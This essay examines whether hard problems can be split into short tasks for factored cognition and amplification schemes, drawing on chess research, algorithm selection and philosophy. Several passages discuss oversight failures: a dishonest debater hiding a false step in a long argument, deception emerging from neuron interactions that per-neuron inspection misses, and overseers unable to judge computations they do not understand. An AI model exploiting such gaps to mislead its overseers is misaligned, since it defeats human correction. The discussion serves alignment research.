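Christiano thought people could handle much harder tasks this way, even Yudkowsky's example of inventing Hessian-free optimisation. In 2018 he wrote that there was a good chance people could learn, with moderate training, to break such a task into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors. If they could, he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations "within something like 1-2 years".

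He didn't expect anyone to carry out a hard task in full. In one kind of demonstration, machine learning would do much of the work, which meant waiting for stronger models. In the other, people would leave parts of the reasoning as stubs, and an ordinary person would supply the answer to each. A sceptic could challenge any stub, and the people would then have to work it out in small steps. This is the task-naming game again, except that somebody has to produce the pieces the sceptic asks for.

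Two years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had materialised. Christiano answered, "I think not." He was happy with the progress on easier questions that he thought raised basically the same problems, but it was "much slower than I had hoped". He said he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. He invited the reader to check again in another year, and to count it as further evidence if even the easy cases didn't look much better by then. The missed date is only weak evidence about whether strategy questions decompose, since a small group can easily take longer than it planned. But the forecast offered one of the few chances to support the argument with something other than more argument, and that support had not arrived by 2020.

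In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how evaluators could get correct and helpful answers from experts in fields the evaluators don't know. Two players debated a puzzling physics question, one of them arguing for a wrong answer, and a judge had to decide who was right. In early free-form debates, the dishonest player could avoid awkward questions by calling them ambiguous. Stricter rules helped with that, but a more serious difficulty remained, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest player can give a long argument for a false conclusion in which every step looks plausible, and the honest player may know that some step is wrong but be unable to find it. Workers who each check a single step of such an argument could easily approve all of them.

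## The case that the difficulty returns in the strategy question

Workers who check an argument one step at a time can go wrong even when someone has supplied every step. Critics of decomposition think the trouble starts earlier, when a worker has to decide what the steps should be. In its textbook, the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the defenders' reply that if workers can split tasks into independent subtasks, they can also split the task of splitting. This follows if every task can be split, but someone who doubts that workers can split the task of choosing subtasks has no reason to accept that premise.

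The regress objection is really three claims that people often run together:

- Endless regress: choosing an approach requires an earlier choice about how to choose, which requires another, so nobody ever starts.
- Equal difficulty: a correct answer to "what should be tried next?" already contains the solution, so finding it is as hard as solving the problem.
- Lost understanding: the tree of workers succeeds only by running a program that none of them grasps, so nobody in it can tell whether the program does what people want.

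A person can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, workers who execute a theorem-proving program step by step face no endless regress, but they may have no idea what they are proving.

### Plans that need earlier plans

Plato gives an early version of the worry in his dialogue *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924). Socrates shows that Meno can't say what virtue is, then suggests that they look for the answer together. Meno asks how Socrates will look for something when he knows nothing about its nature, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates turns this into the dilemma that nobody can inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to inquire about. His version leaves out Meno's question about recognition.

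Socrates replies that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so research is a kind of remembering. He adds that believing the dilemma would make people idle. A plainer reply is that people usually know something about what they are looking for. Someone who has to factor 8051 doesn't know the factors but knows what a factor is, and can recognise a correct pair by multiplying. Recognising an answer is harder when nobody can say what would count as one, as with virtue, and perhaps with "a promising approach".

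Earlier in the conversation, Meno defined virtue as the ability to get good things with justice, and agreed that justice is a part of virtue. Socrates objected that nobody can know a part of virtue without knowing virtue itself, so Meno would have to answer the same question again. This decomposition fails because the subquestion depends on the answer to the original question.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar argument about planning in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the view that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a rule or plan and then carries it out. But considering a plan is itself an act, and people can do it intelligently or stupidly. If doing it intelligently required an earlier act of planning, that act would require another, and nobody could ever begin.

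In one of Ryle's examples, a hero about to rescue a drowning man has to think of a relevant maxim rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of logic. If choosing the maxim took separate reflection, he would have to reflect on how best to reflect before he could get into the water. Ryle also points out that finding a maxim isn't enough. No general rule covers every detail of a particular situation, so a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy still has to be competent to apply them. The same is true of a worker who receives good advice from another.

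Ryle agrees that people often plan before they act. His argument refutes only the claim that they always have to, and Christiano can accept that refutation. Some workers will answer strategy questions without consulting anyone. Meta-execution already requires this of any copy that has used up its budget. In one scheme that Ought describes, workers can call other workers, who can call others, up to a limit of *n* calls for the whole run, so the questions have to stop. HCH is the case with no limit on *n*.

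A limit on calls makes the workers stop, but the last ones may have nothing useful to contribute. Some philosophers have tried to stop Ryle's regress in a similar way, by supposing that the right rule takes effect automatically, without anyone considering it. Julia Tanney objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that this leaves unexplained the agent's success, which the rule was introduced to explain. Christiano has an easier job, because he needs a procedure that works, not a theory of intelligence. He doesn't have to explain how the workers at the bottom choose well, provided they do. But then the workers already had some of the skill at choosing before anyone arranged them in a tree.

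### What a regress costs

A simple model shows when a chain of strategy questions is harmless. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a question takes *c* hours of direct work and needs *b* strategy questions first. Each of those costs *r* times as much as the question it serves, and needs *b* strategy questions of its own. The total is

c + brc + (br)²c + (br)³c + … = c/(1 − br)

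provided that *br* is below 1. With *b* = 3 and *r* = 1/4, the total is 4*c*. A problem with ten hours of direct work would take 40 hours altogether, even if the questions never stopped. With *r* = 1/3, every level costs as much as the one above it, so the total has no limit.

Real questions can't keep shrinking, since it takes time even to read one. So suppose that workers answer any question with less than a minute of direct work unaided. For the same ten-hour problem, still with three strategy questions at each step, the totals are:

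| Cost of a strategy question, relative to the question it serves | Total hours if the questions never stop | Total hours if workers answer the smallest unaided |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 40 | 33 |
| One third | No limit | 70 |
| One half | No limit | 1,710 |
| The same | No limit | No limit |

Endless regress is therefore mainly a danger if strategy questions are close to as hard as the problems they serve. When they are clearly easier, workers soon reach questions they can answer unaided. The total work can still be very large, but workers can do much of it in parallel. If a different worker takes each of the three questions at each step, the 1,710 hours of work can be finished in just under 20 hours.

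The model assumes that all strategy questions get easier at the same rate and that every answer is correct. If the questions along even one branch stop getting easier, and the workers insist on finishing it, they will never return to the problem.

### Advice that already contains the solution

For Euclid's theorem, "multiply the primes together and add one" is an excellent answer to "what should I try?", but it leaves very little of the proof to do. A worker who always received perfect advice about the next step could solve any solvable problem by following it, so whoever gives the advice must be doing most of the difficult work.

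People who are stuck on a problem can often think of many subquestions but not one that would help. They may find the helpful question only after asking some less helpful ones. For example, someone trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes might start by assuming that there are finitely many and looking for a contradiction, and only later see that it is clearer to ask how to produce a prime missing from a given list. A worker who has time for only a few questions may not get that far. Asking a colleague for the best question may not help, because the colleague may have to go through the same sequence.

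However, advice can be useful long before it is perfect. As another invented example, suppose exactly one of 100 approaches works, and all seem equally likely to be the one. Trying an approach takes ten hours and shows whether it works. A worker who tries them in random order needs 50.5 attempts on average, or 505 hours.

Now an adviser picks out 50 approaches and claims that the right one is among them. If the claim is true, a worker who starts with those 50 needs 255 hours on average. If it is false, the worker spends 500 hours on the wrong half and then another 255 on average, which makes 755. An adviser who is right with probability *p* brings the expected time to

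255p + 755(1 − p) = 755 − 500p

This is below 505 only when *p* is above 1/2. An adviser who is right 60% of the time saves 50 hours on average, so the worker saves time overall if getting the advice takes less than that.

Advice that narrows the search further can be wrong more often and still save time. In this model, an adviser who picks ten approaches out of a hundred saves time if the right one is among them more than one time in ten. The adviser only has to do better than someone choosing ten at random, which requires far less than knowing the solution.

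So a useful strategy answer doesn't have to contain the solution. This doesn't show that workers can beat chance on an unfamiliar problem, and the model makes their situation easier than it usually is. They start with a list that includes a working approach, and every ten hours they find out clearly whether an approach works. On an open problem, perhaps nothing on the list works. The worker will then spend 1,000 hours finding that out, however well the adviser ranks the list.

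### A split that exists and a split that someone finds

A problem may have a good decomposition that none of the workers can find. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah made this point by comparing HCH with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In an idealised debate, one system gives an answer and supports it with statements that together imply it. The other picks any one of those statements, the first supports it in the same way, and they continue until they reach a statement that the judge can check. If both play as well as possible, the correct answer can win whenever some tree of statements supports it and the judge can check every statement at the bottom. In HCH, it isn't enough for such a tree to exist, because the workers also have to find it.

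A textbook exercise in linear algebra shows the difference. Let *T* be a linear map from a seven-dimensional real space to itself, and let *I* be the map that leaves every vector unchanged. The task is to show that applying *T*² + *T* + *I* repeatedly can never send every vector to zero. Because seven is odd, there is a nonzero vector *v* that *T* sends to λ*v* for some real λ. Applying *T*² + *T* + *I* to *v* multiplies it by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ and is always positive. Repeated application therefore never sends *v* to zero.

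A judge who has never heard of linear maps can still check that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. If the opponent attacks that statement, the judge doesn't have to understand the rest. But in HCH, a worker would have to think of using *v*. "What stays the same?", the stock question used to solve the cube puzzle, might suggest looking for a vector that *T* keeps on the same line. Somebody would still need to know or discover that such a vector always exists in a seven-dimensional space.

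Debate still requires someone to do this search. In the idealised version, the two systems can find the tree because of their training, whereas HCH has to produce that ability from short tasks.

Shah is less pessimistic about HCH than this comparison might suggest, because he doesn't think critics should rule out brute force. If each worker asks two questions and the tree is 99 levels deep, it has about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly 10³⁰. With perfect distillation, 99 rounds of training would approximate that tree, and Shah doesn't expect reasoning on that scale to resemble one person's thinking. But 10³⁰ is also the number of possible strings of 30 decimal digits, so the workers would still have to make good suggestions.

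### Why companies are bad at splitting problems

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks experience of organisations shows that people find good ways to divide up only some problems. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy", in what he presented as a one-sided reaction rather than his considered view. Its defenders say that the workers, unlike real bureaucrats, would all be trying to help. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are trying to help too, and he attributes much of their trouble to the difficulty of coordination.

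Wentworth compares a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract with an owner who is also a lawyer. The hired lawyer knows the law and the first owner knows what the contract is for, but Wentworth would usually expect the owner who knows both to write a much better contract. An engineer who shared his doubts described working in teams of about ten. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to realise that the customers needed something slightly different. A manager who gave "the laser problem" to a laser specialist would have divided the work in the wrong place, and might not have found out until someone had solved the problem.

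Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets split some problems well. He objects to a plan that needs people to split nearly all problems, since a single subproblem that nobody can split may ruin it. If a project has 1,000 subproblems, and workers have a 99.9% chance of being able to split each one, independently of the others, the chance that they can split them all is about 37%. But this calculation assumes one fixed plan. Workers who notice they are stuck can look for another plan that avoids the difficult subproblem, though that means going back to the strategy question.

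Shah replies that HCH differs from a company in several ways. Copies of one model would have less office politics. Their designers could also work out an elaborate procedure once for every copy to follow, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each employee. Wei Dai, who has his own doubts about HCH, adds that in economists' models, most of the inefficiency in firms and markets comes from people having different interests.

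Wentworth answers that people with the same goals still need to find out how much their choices burden each other. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some housemates trusted each other to be honest about risks but often spent hours a week negotiating rules. Replacing the rules with a charge for each unit of infection risk made coordinating much easier. Copies of one worker might have no conflicts of interest, but they too would have to find out what the others had learned. Better procedures could reduce that work, and experiments with workers who follow them would have to measure how much.

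### Workers who run what they do not understand

Even if the workers find a split that works, they may not understand what they are doing together. This is one reason for Yudkowsky's example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, where workers with one day each must invent Hessian-free optimisation. He admitted the method was slightly out of date, but he wanted an idea that no everyday comparison could explain. Acceleration gives people some feeling for second derivatives, but he thought nothing similar would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design.

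The Hessian of a function is a table of its second derivatives, which describe how its slopes change. For a neural network with a million adjustable numbers, the table has 10¹² entries. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing it out by calculating only how the slopes change along one direction at a time. For example, the function *x*² + 3*xy* has slope 2*x* + 3*y* in the *x* direction and 3*x* in the *y* direction. The slopes are 5 and 3 at the point (1, 1), and 5.2 and 3.3 at (1.1, 1). Subtracting the first pair from the second and dividing by 0.1 gives 2 and 3, which is one column of the table.

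A worker who knows only algebra could do that calculation correctly without knowing what the 2 and the 3 mean. It is much harder to see how such workers would come to ask for it.

Yudkowsky worries about control as well as ability. In his view, an agent's good values apply to what the agent understands. He reverses John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which an English speaker follows written rules to produce sensible replies in Chinese. If the room understands Chinese and the person doesn't, the person can't use the room to order the food they like. Likewise, good people who operate the parts of a huge computation can't tell whether it is using Hessian-free optimisation for good or evil.

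Alex Zhu, who raised the problem of "human transistors" in the comments, turned this into a dilemma about brain uploading. Workers acting as transistors would together form a virtual machine that does the reasoning, much as an ant colony can do complicated things that no ant understands. Unless the workers know how to make such a machine safe, they must either leave brain uploading unsolved or risk running an unsafe machine.

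The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warns of the same mistake in the study of neural networks. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but deception could arise from how neurons interact, and researchers who examined a network one neuron at a time could miss it. A useful decomposition has to produce pieces that are individually harmless and can't coordinate towards a bad outcome.

Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thinks systems become dangerous because of particular optimisation pressures, and he hopes to avoid those pressures at every stage. He would begin with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them into more capable ones without introducing such optimisation, and then repeat the process. If this works, a worker's ignorance may make the system less competent without making it hostile. In the factoring example, the first copy's ignorance did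 no harm because another copy understood the approach and a third checked the product.

One commenter compared such a system to a company, which can do things that none of its employees could do alone. Executives don't know most of the details, but they roughly understand the overall plan, which helps keep the company from doing something wildly different from what they want. A tree of workers might be safe for the same reason if those near the top understood the plan. The comparison doesn't help with meta-execution when copies near the top see only pointers.

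Christiano also questions whether understanding has to be in one head. Workers could pass around a theory as "whatever satisfies both A and B", with one person responsible for A and another for B. He asked Zhu what a person can do with knowledge in their own head that a group couldn't do with the same knowledge spread among its members. He didn't accept calculus, which had come up earlier, as an example. He thinks workers can divide up anything that can be stated formally, and that intuition only helps them reach sooner the conclusions that formal steps would eventually reach.

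This is a good answer for a theory that already exists. Once someone has written down the rules of calculus, thousands of people can each apply one of them. Yudkowsky's workers start without those rules, so they would first have to come up with some worth writing down.

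## The case that knowing what to try comes from practice

People may recognise a promising next step without reasoning their way to it. If this ability comes from practice, asking an inexperienced worker what to try won't help much. The best-known evidence comes from chess.

### What chess masters see

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, grandmasters mentioned about as many moves as weaker players did, though he had expected them to plan longer sequences. But masters quickly came up with good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot thought that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong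 amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is all the time a worker gets in Ought's thought experiment.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) had a master, a strong amateur and a beginner each look at a chess position for five seconds and then try to set it up from memory on an empty board. When the positions were from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master lost this advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

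Chase and Simon thought the master relied on familiar patterns, not just a better memory. He saw groups of four or five pieces and remembered each group as a single item, so five items were enough for more than 20 pieces. Knowing the particular game made little difference. In a further test with nine positions, he recognised four and recalled 83% of their pieces correctly, compared with 79% for the rest. Chase and Simon concluded that after years of practice, players perceive quickly what they once had to work out slowly.

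This study had three participants, and remembering a position isn't the same as choosing a move. Later experiments found that strong players keep some of their advantage even on random boards. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes that other researchers have criticised de Groot's work for its small sample, its statistics and its choice of players.

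His finding about search has also only partly held up. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes later studies that included weaker players than his and found that stronger players search more. Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet used very complex positions and found large differences in how far ahead players looked and how many positions they considered. They concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search more when the position requires it.

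Exploratory problems are more like the complex positions, so we shouldn't expect recognition to replace search on them. But it can make the search manageable. If every position has 30 legal moves, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, possible sequences of four moves. A player who notices three good candidates in each position has only 81 sequences to consider.

### Speaking up without being asked

A comment in an online discussion of factored cognition, apparently by Steven Byrnes, explains why a tree of questions might miss this kind of knowledge. He pictures the mind as a very large number of small routines, each of which does nothing most of the time but interrupts when a particular cue appears. In chess, one routine might suggest protecting the queen whenever the board has certain features. Considering a move brings a new position to mind, which may set off other routines.

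His other example is the rule that a program written in Python runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. The rule isn't quite true, but programmers can rely on it because other routines catch the exceptions. One interrupts when the program contains a file path, another when it draws windows and buttons. The programmer doesn't have to ask whether anything in the program might break the rule.

He compares this to a team meeting. When a colleague suggests an idea, somebody who has been sitting quietly will say they tried it last week without success. In factored cognition, that person would present a report and leave before the colleague made the suggestion. This made him "cautiously pessimistic" about the approach, though he also thought it was worth trying.

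A tree could imitate the interruptions by checking for every familiar group of pieces at every step. Psychologists commonly estimate that a chess master knows about 50,000 such groups. Suppose we gave each group to a different worker and asked every worker, at each step, whether their group was on the board and what to try if it was. A hundred steps would take five million questions, but Christiano's hypothetical trees are often much larger. Compiling the 50,000 groups would be harder, because the master can't list them and someone would have to play a great deal of chess to find out which ones are worth including.

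*Intuition*, an essay from a series on factored cognition, makes a similar point about what it calls cognitive primitives, the steps a person's brain carries out without the person seeing how, such as predicting where a ball will land or knowing that a conjecture is probably true. Nobody can decompose their own primitives, so a tree has to get by with the ones its workers already have or help them acquire new ones. Acquiring one usually takes talent and a lot of experience. A skill that takes 10,000 hours to acquire would take one worker 40,000 fifteen-minute shifts, and dividing those shifts among 40,000 workers would give each of them only fifteen minutes of practice. The essay concludes that a tree can start with an expert's primitives but can't add many more.

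Rohin Shah has cited the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a hard case for decomposition. In the story, Ramanujan solved a difficult problem at once and explained that he had asked himself what the answer should be, realised it should be a continued fraction, and then asked which one. Hardly anyone else could have answered these two questions, even though anyone could have asked them and a defender of decomposition might count them as good strategy questions.

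### A function that short workers cannot read

In a 2016 essay on amplification, Christiano described a formal version of this problem, which he calls an obstruction. An obstruction is a way of dividing all possible agents into two groups so that amplifying an agent in the weaker group never makes it as good as an agent in the stronger one.

Suppose a person's brain holds a function *f* that assigns a random value, 0 or 1, to every string of bits. The only way to learn the value for a string is to read its bits to the person, one per second, after which they tell you the answer.

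Now suppose that no session can last longer than five seconds. Short sessions can collect the value of *f* for all 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 strings of one to five bits. Because *f* is random, these values don't help predict its value for any of the 64 strings of six bits. More workers don't help, since each of them also has only five seconds. Further rounds of amplification don't help either, because they combine agents that have at most the 62 values with a person who can supply only the same 62. This is a small case of Christiano's proof. In general, if sessions last N seconds, agents that rely on *f* only for strings of up to N bits can never be amplified into one that has its value for a longer string.

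This obstruction arises only when the function's value for the whole string has no usable connection with its values for the parts. If *f* were instead 1 whenever a string contained an odd number of ones, workers could each count the ones in a short piece and add up the results, even for a string of a million bits. A mathematician's feeling, after a month on a problem, that one approach will work may be partly like the original *f*. The feeling is surely less random, but the workers can't use structure that nobody has found.

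Christiano thinks the seriousness of the obstruction depends on what *f* contains:

- If its values are just random bits, losing them doesn't matter, because any other random bits would do as well.
- If they contain details of what the person values, he thinks the loss is tolerable. An agent could still understand that people don't want anything terrible to happen and want to stay in control, and it could learn the details later.
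- If they contain information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, an agent without *f* may lose out to a competitor that has it.

Knowing what to try next belongs in the last category.

Wei Dai's example is translation. A skilled translator knows a great deal about both languages but can use much of it only when reading whole sentences in context. If each worker sees only a word or short phrase, the system loses some of that knowledge. Christiano accepts this and proposes dividing the task anyway. The system would have what he calls an impoverished overseer, one who can respond only to the billion most common queries, and it would later recover the missing skill by learning from outside sources such as texts and human experts. Wei Dai replies that if most of the skill has to come from outside, it is unclear what the tree adds to ordinary machine learning.

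### Finding out which worker was wrong

Practice improves a skill only if the learner can use the results to change something. Neural networks usually do this by backpropagation. The training program works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect it, then adjusts all the connections slightly. Wei Dai asked what the equivalent would be for a tree of questions. If a customer returns a bad translation, which of the thousands of workers should have answered differently?

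Another researcher, William Saunders, suggested asking workers to do the debugging. They would start at the top of the tree, where the customer has supplied the correct answer, and ask how each of the answers below would have to change to produce it. They would then do the same for each of those answers, working down the tree. Saunders expected one pass to take about as much work as producing the translation had, because each part of the tree would need attention only once.

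Wei Dai pointed out that knowing the correct answer to a question often doesn't determine which step in answering it went wrong. For a simpler example than translation, suppose a worker has to estimate how many seats a hall has. One helper reports 12 rows and another reports 20 seats per row, so the worker answers 240. The hall turns out to have 300. Perhaps there are 15 rows of 20, or 12 rows of 25. Both reports might also be right, and the worker might have missed seats in a balcony by only multiplying the two numbers.

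Saunders replied that backpropagation has the same difficulty, and that it adjusts everything a little and leaves later rounds of feedback to correct any mistakes. This is reasonable for the numbers in a neural network, but a judgment like "this phrase is an idiom" may have no slightly different version. Saunders agreed that trying combinations of changes could take exponentially long. If 30 yes-or-no answers contributed to a mistake, more than a billion different sets of them could be the wrong ones. Saunders hoped that workers who understood each step could rule out most of the combinations.

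Wei Dai also compared this with how a programmer debugs ordinary translation software. The programmer looks at the output of one part of the program, sees that it doesn't make sense, and then looks at the parts that fed into it. This works because the programmer knows the language. Workers who see only fragments can't use that kind of judgement, which they were supposed to be acquiring.

Christiano didn't expect to repair trees in this way. He would add each failure to a collection of past experiences and rely on whatever process makes decisions from that collection. He aimed to make fewer errors than an ordinary learning system in the first place, rather than to correct them in the same way. Saunders gave an example of what this might involve. A worker finds nothing about a vase in the collection, handles it carelessly and breaks it. The system works out that knowing vases are breakable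 would have helped, and adds that fact to the collection. The next worker who looks up the vase is careful. It is uncertain whether the system can work out which missing fact would have helped, because no worker saw more than a small part of the original decision.

Recording a lesson is harder still if the workers don't have the necessary concept. Wei Dai's example was implicature, linguists' term for something a speaker suggests without stating. A thousand bad translations might all result from missed implicatures, but workers who had never heard of the idea would have to invent it before they could record the lesson.

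### Twenty hidden gates

Ordinary machine learning finds its methods by trying many settings and keeping those that work. Wei Dai asked whether workers would have to search for a good tree in the same way. Christiano had earlier called this "scary business", because such a search would bring back the usual safety problems of machine learning. He now said that some trial and error was necessary, though people should be careful with it and try to minimize it. He gave his example of a random circuit in a black box in this context, since at some point people can only guess and check what the circuit does.

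He was conceding a lot. A logic gate with two inputs takes one of four possible pairs of bits and returns a 0 or a 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. A circuit of 20 gates can therefore have 16²⁰ combinations of types, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, even if the workers already know how the gates are connected. Trying them all at a trillion combinations per second would take about 38,000 years.

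Workers wouldn't always need to try every combination, because many behave identically and a single test can rule out a large share of the others. If the box has only ten input wires, workers can try all 1,024 possible inputs and write down the results without knowing anything about the gates. But when the box has a hundred input wires and the tests reveal no pattern, the question "which combination should be tried next?" has no good answer, no matter how many smaller questions the workers divide it into.

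Experience wouldn't help much here either. Someone who had opened a thousand random circuits might know some useful tests, but would still have to guess the rest when opening the next one. Practice helps when new problems resemble old ones in ways a learner can pick up, as positions from real chess games do. The random circuit is more like the scattered pieces, on which the master did no better than the beginner.

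### Whether distillation can supply the practice

Defenders of decomposition can reply that the model that learns from the workers can get this practice, so the workers don't need to get it all themselves. Over many rounds of distillation, the model is trained on far more problems than any person could work through, and it may learn to identify good next steps that no individual worker would notice.

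AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned this way. Its neural network started with random settings and no examples of human play. For any Go position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates who will win. A search then follows the most promising sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and spends more time on moves that continue to look good. In training, it followed 1,600 such sequences before choosing each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions.

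The program plays against itself until the game ends. It then retrains the network to give each move a probability close to the one the search gave it, and to predict who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. The strongest version trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

DeepMind measured AlphaGo Zero's strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The network alone, which chose each move without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the original AlphaGo, which used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Practice had therefore let recognition replace a lot of search, but not all of it. Even after 29 million games, the network alone would almost never beat the full program, which was rated 2,130 points higher.

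Because every game has a clear winner, AlphaGo Zero could get from game results much of what Saunders and Wei Dai were trying to get from a question tree. It trains its network to associate every position in a game with the final result, without identifying the move that lost. This includes positions where the eventual loser was ahead, so the network can learn something false from any single game. Over millions of games these errors tend to average out, because good positions lead to wins more often than bad ones. The game's result also provides the outside check that Yudkowsky found missing from amplification, since it can correct the network even when the network and the search agree on a mistake.

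Distillation doesn't provide this correction by itself. If a model learns only to reproduce the tree's answers, and the tree can't read *f* for long strings, the model can't learn those values either. External feedback can provide the correction because it adds information the workers didn't have. Proof checkers can supply this feedback for finished formal proofs, and test suites can supply it for many programs. Much open research has no comparable check. A failed experiment may mean that the approach was bad or that someone used the wrong equipment, and a research group that completes ten projects a year has too few results to average out its mistakes.

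Even with enough feedback, a model that learns from it may not be able to explain what it recognises. Wei Dai suggested that the people in charge could train separate models on real measurements and give the workers access to them. Christiano agreed that a final system might look something like this. He added that amplification would probably still have to reproduce or verify most of such a model's implicit reasoning, so that overseers could judge what the model was doing.

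## Is choosing an approach easier than solving the problem? Algorithm selection as a test

Algorithm selection is a measurable version of the question "which approach looks promising?" Computer scientists often have several programs for the same kind of problem, any of which may be far faster than the others on a particular case, and they have to choose which to run. Researchers have proved theorems about when this choice is easy and held competitions to measure how well programs can make it.

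The standard framework comes from Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a technical report by John Rice that became a journal article in 1976. It has five parts:

- the problems that may come up;
- features, which are properties of a problem that a program can measure, written f(x) for a problem x;
- the algorithms in the portfolio;
- a performance measure m(a, x), such as the time algorithm a takes on problem x;
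- a selection map S, which takes the features of a problem and returns an algorithm.

The aim is to find a map S that makes m(S(f(x)), x) as good as possible on average.

Suppose the problems are to factor 8051 and 8047, and the portfolio contains the two approaches from earlier, dividing by primes and looking for a difference of squares. Performance is the number of primes or squares tried. One possible feature is whether the gap between the number and the next square is a square. For 8051 the gap is 49, which is a square, and for 8047 it is 53, which isn't. A selector that looks for a difference of squares when the gap is a square, and divides by primes otherwise, chooses the better approach both times. But measuring this feature is the same as trying the first square, so the selector has already solved the problem for 8051 by the time it chooses an approach.

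| Method | Steps for 8051 | Steps for 8047 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always divide by primes | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Always look for a difference of squares | 1 | 227 | 228 |
| Choose perfectly, at no cost | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Alternate between the two, division first | 2 | 11 | 13 |

Researchers usually compare a selector with the single best solver and with a perfect selector. Here the single best solver is division, which needs 29 steps, and a perfect selector needs 7, so the gap is 22 steps. Alternating between solvers, without choosing one, needs 13 steps, which closes 16 of those 22 steps, or 73% of the gap.

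### When the choice is the answer

Some portfolios make choosing exactly as hard as solving. For any problem with a yes-or-no answer, a portfolio could consist of one program that always prints "yes" and another that always prints "no". Both finish instantly and exactly one is right each time, so picking the right program is the same as answering the question.

The same portfolio shows that perfect selection is sometimes impossible. Suppose the question is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case, so no selector can always choose correctly between "yes" and "no". Selection is even harder when the portfolio can contain arbitrary programs. A theorem by another Rice, the logician Henry Rice, implies that no general procedure can tell which programs compute a given function correctly, let alone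 which is fastest.

These proofs concern selectors that are never wrong. A selector can still be right most of the time. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) found this for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the true-or-false variables in a logical formula can be set to make the whole formula true. Using features that usually took a few seconds to compute, its classifier guessed the answer correctly for 94% of randomly generated formulas and 92% of industrial ones. For formulas designed by hand, it was right only 70% of the time, and 40% of those it labelled satisfiable were unsatisfiable. For the yes/no portfolio, these guesses would be the final answers, and nobody could tell which were wrong without solving the formulas.

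### Averaging over every possible problem

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1997, gives another reason to doubt that a selector can do well, though only under strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that a method searches a finite set of candidates, each with a value from a finite list, and learns a candidate's value only by examining it. The method's score depends only on the values it finds, and examining the same candidate again doesn't count. The theorem also assumes that every possible assignment of values to candidates is equally likely. Under these assumptions, all methods do equally well on average after examining the same number of candidates.

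An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a method opens first, it finds a prize in four of the arrangements. In two of the other four, it finds a prize in the second box it opens, whichever box that is. In one of the remaining two, the last box has a prize, and in the other all three boxes are empty. No order of opening the boxes can change these numbers, even if the method chooses each box based on what it has already found.

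*Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (Pellegrino and Mauro, 2026) cites the theorem as a reason to choose a different algorithm for each problem. But a selector that examines a few candidates and then picks a method is itself a search method, so under the same assumptions it does no better than any other. Selection can help only if the problems people meet are not distributed as the theorem assumes.

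There are 2^(2¹⁰⁰) functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to every string of 100 bits, and almost none can be described much more briefly than by listing all their values. People rarely want to solve a problem that has no shorter description. Christiano's hidden circuit is closer to the average case in the theorem, which is why experience with other circuits helps so little.

### Running everything in turn

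The yes/no portfolio is difficult because nobody can check which program is right. When answers are easy to check, choosing matters much less.

Suppose a portfolio has *k* methods, the fastest of which finds a correct answer in *t* steps, and checking that answer takes *c* steps. Give each method one step in turn, and count the time spent checking a method's proposals as part of that method's share. When the fastest method has had *t* + *c* steps, no other method has had more, so the total is at most

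*k*(*t* + *c*)

A perfect selector that also checked its answer would need *t* + *c*. Perfect selection therefore saves at most a factor of *k*, ignoring the cost of switching between methods. With *k* processors, all the methods can run at once, and the perfect selector saves no time. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018) describe the perfect selector as a parallel run with no overhead that stops when the first algorithm finishes (*The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*).

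Running both programs in the yes/no portfolio doesn't help, because one answers "yes" and the other "no". But we could replace them with a program that searches for a setting that makes the formula true and one that searches for a proof that no such setting exists. We can check either result, and alternating between the two programs takes at most twice as much work as running only the right one. Knowing which to run, which was as hard as finding the solution in the original portfolio, now saves at most half the work, though the work that remains may still be enormous.

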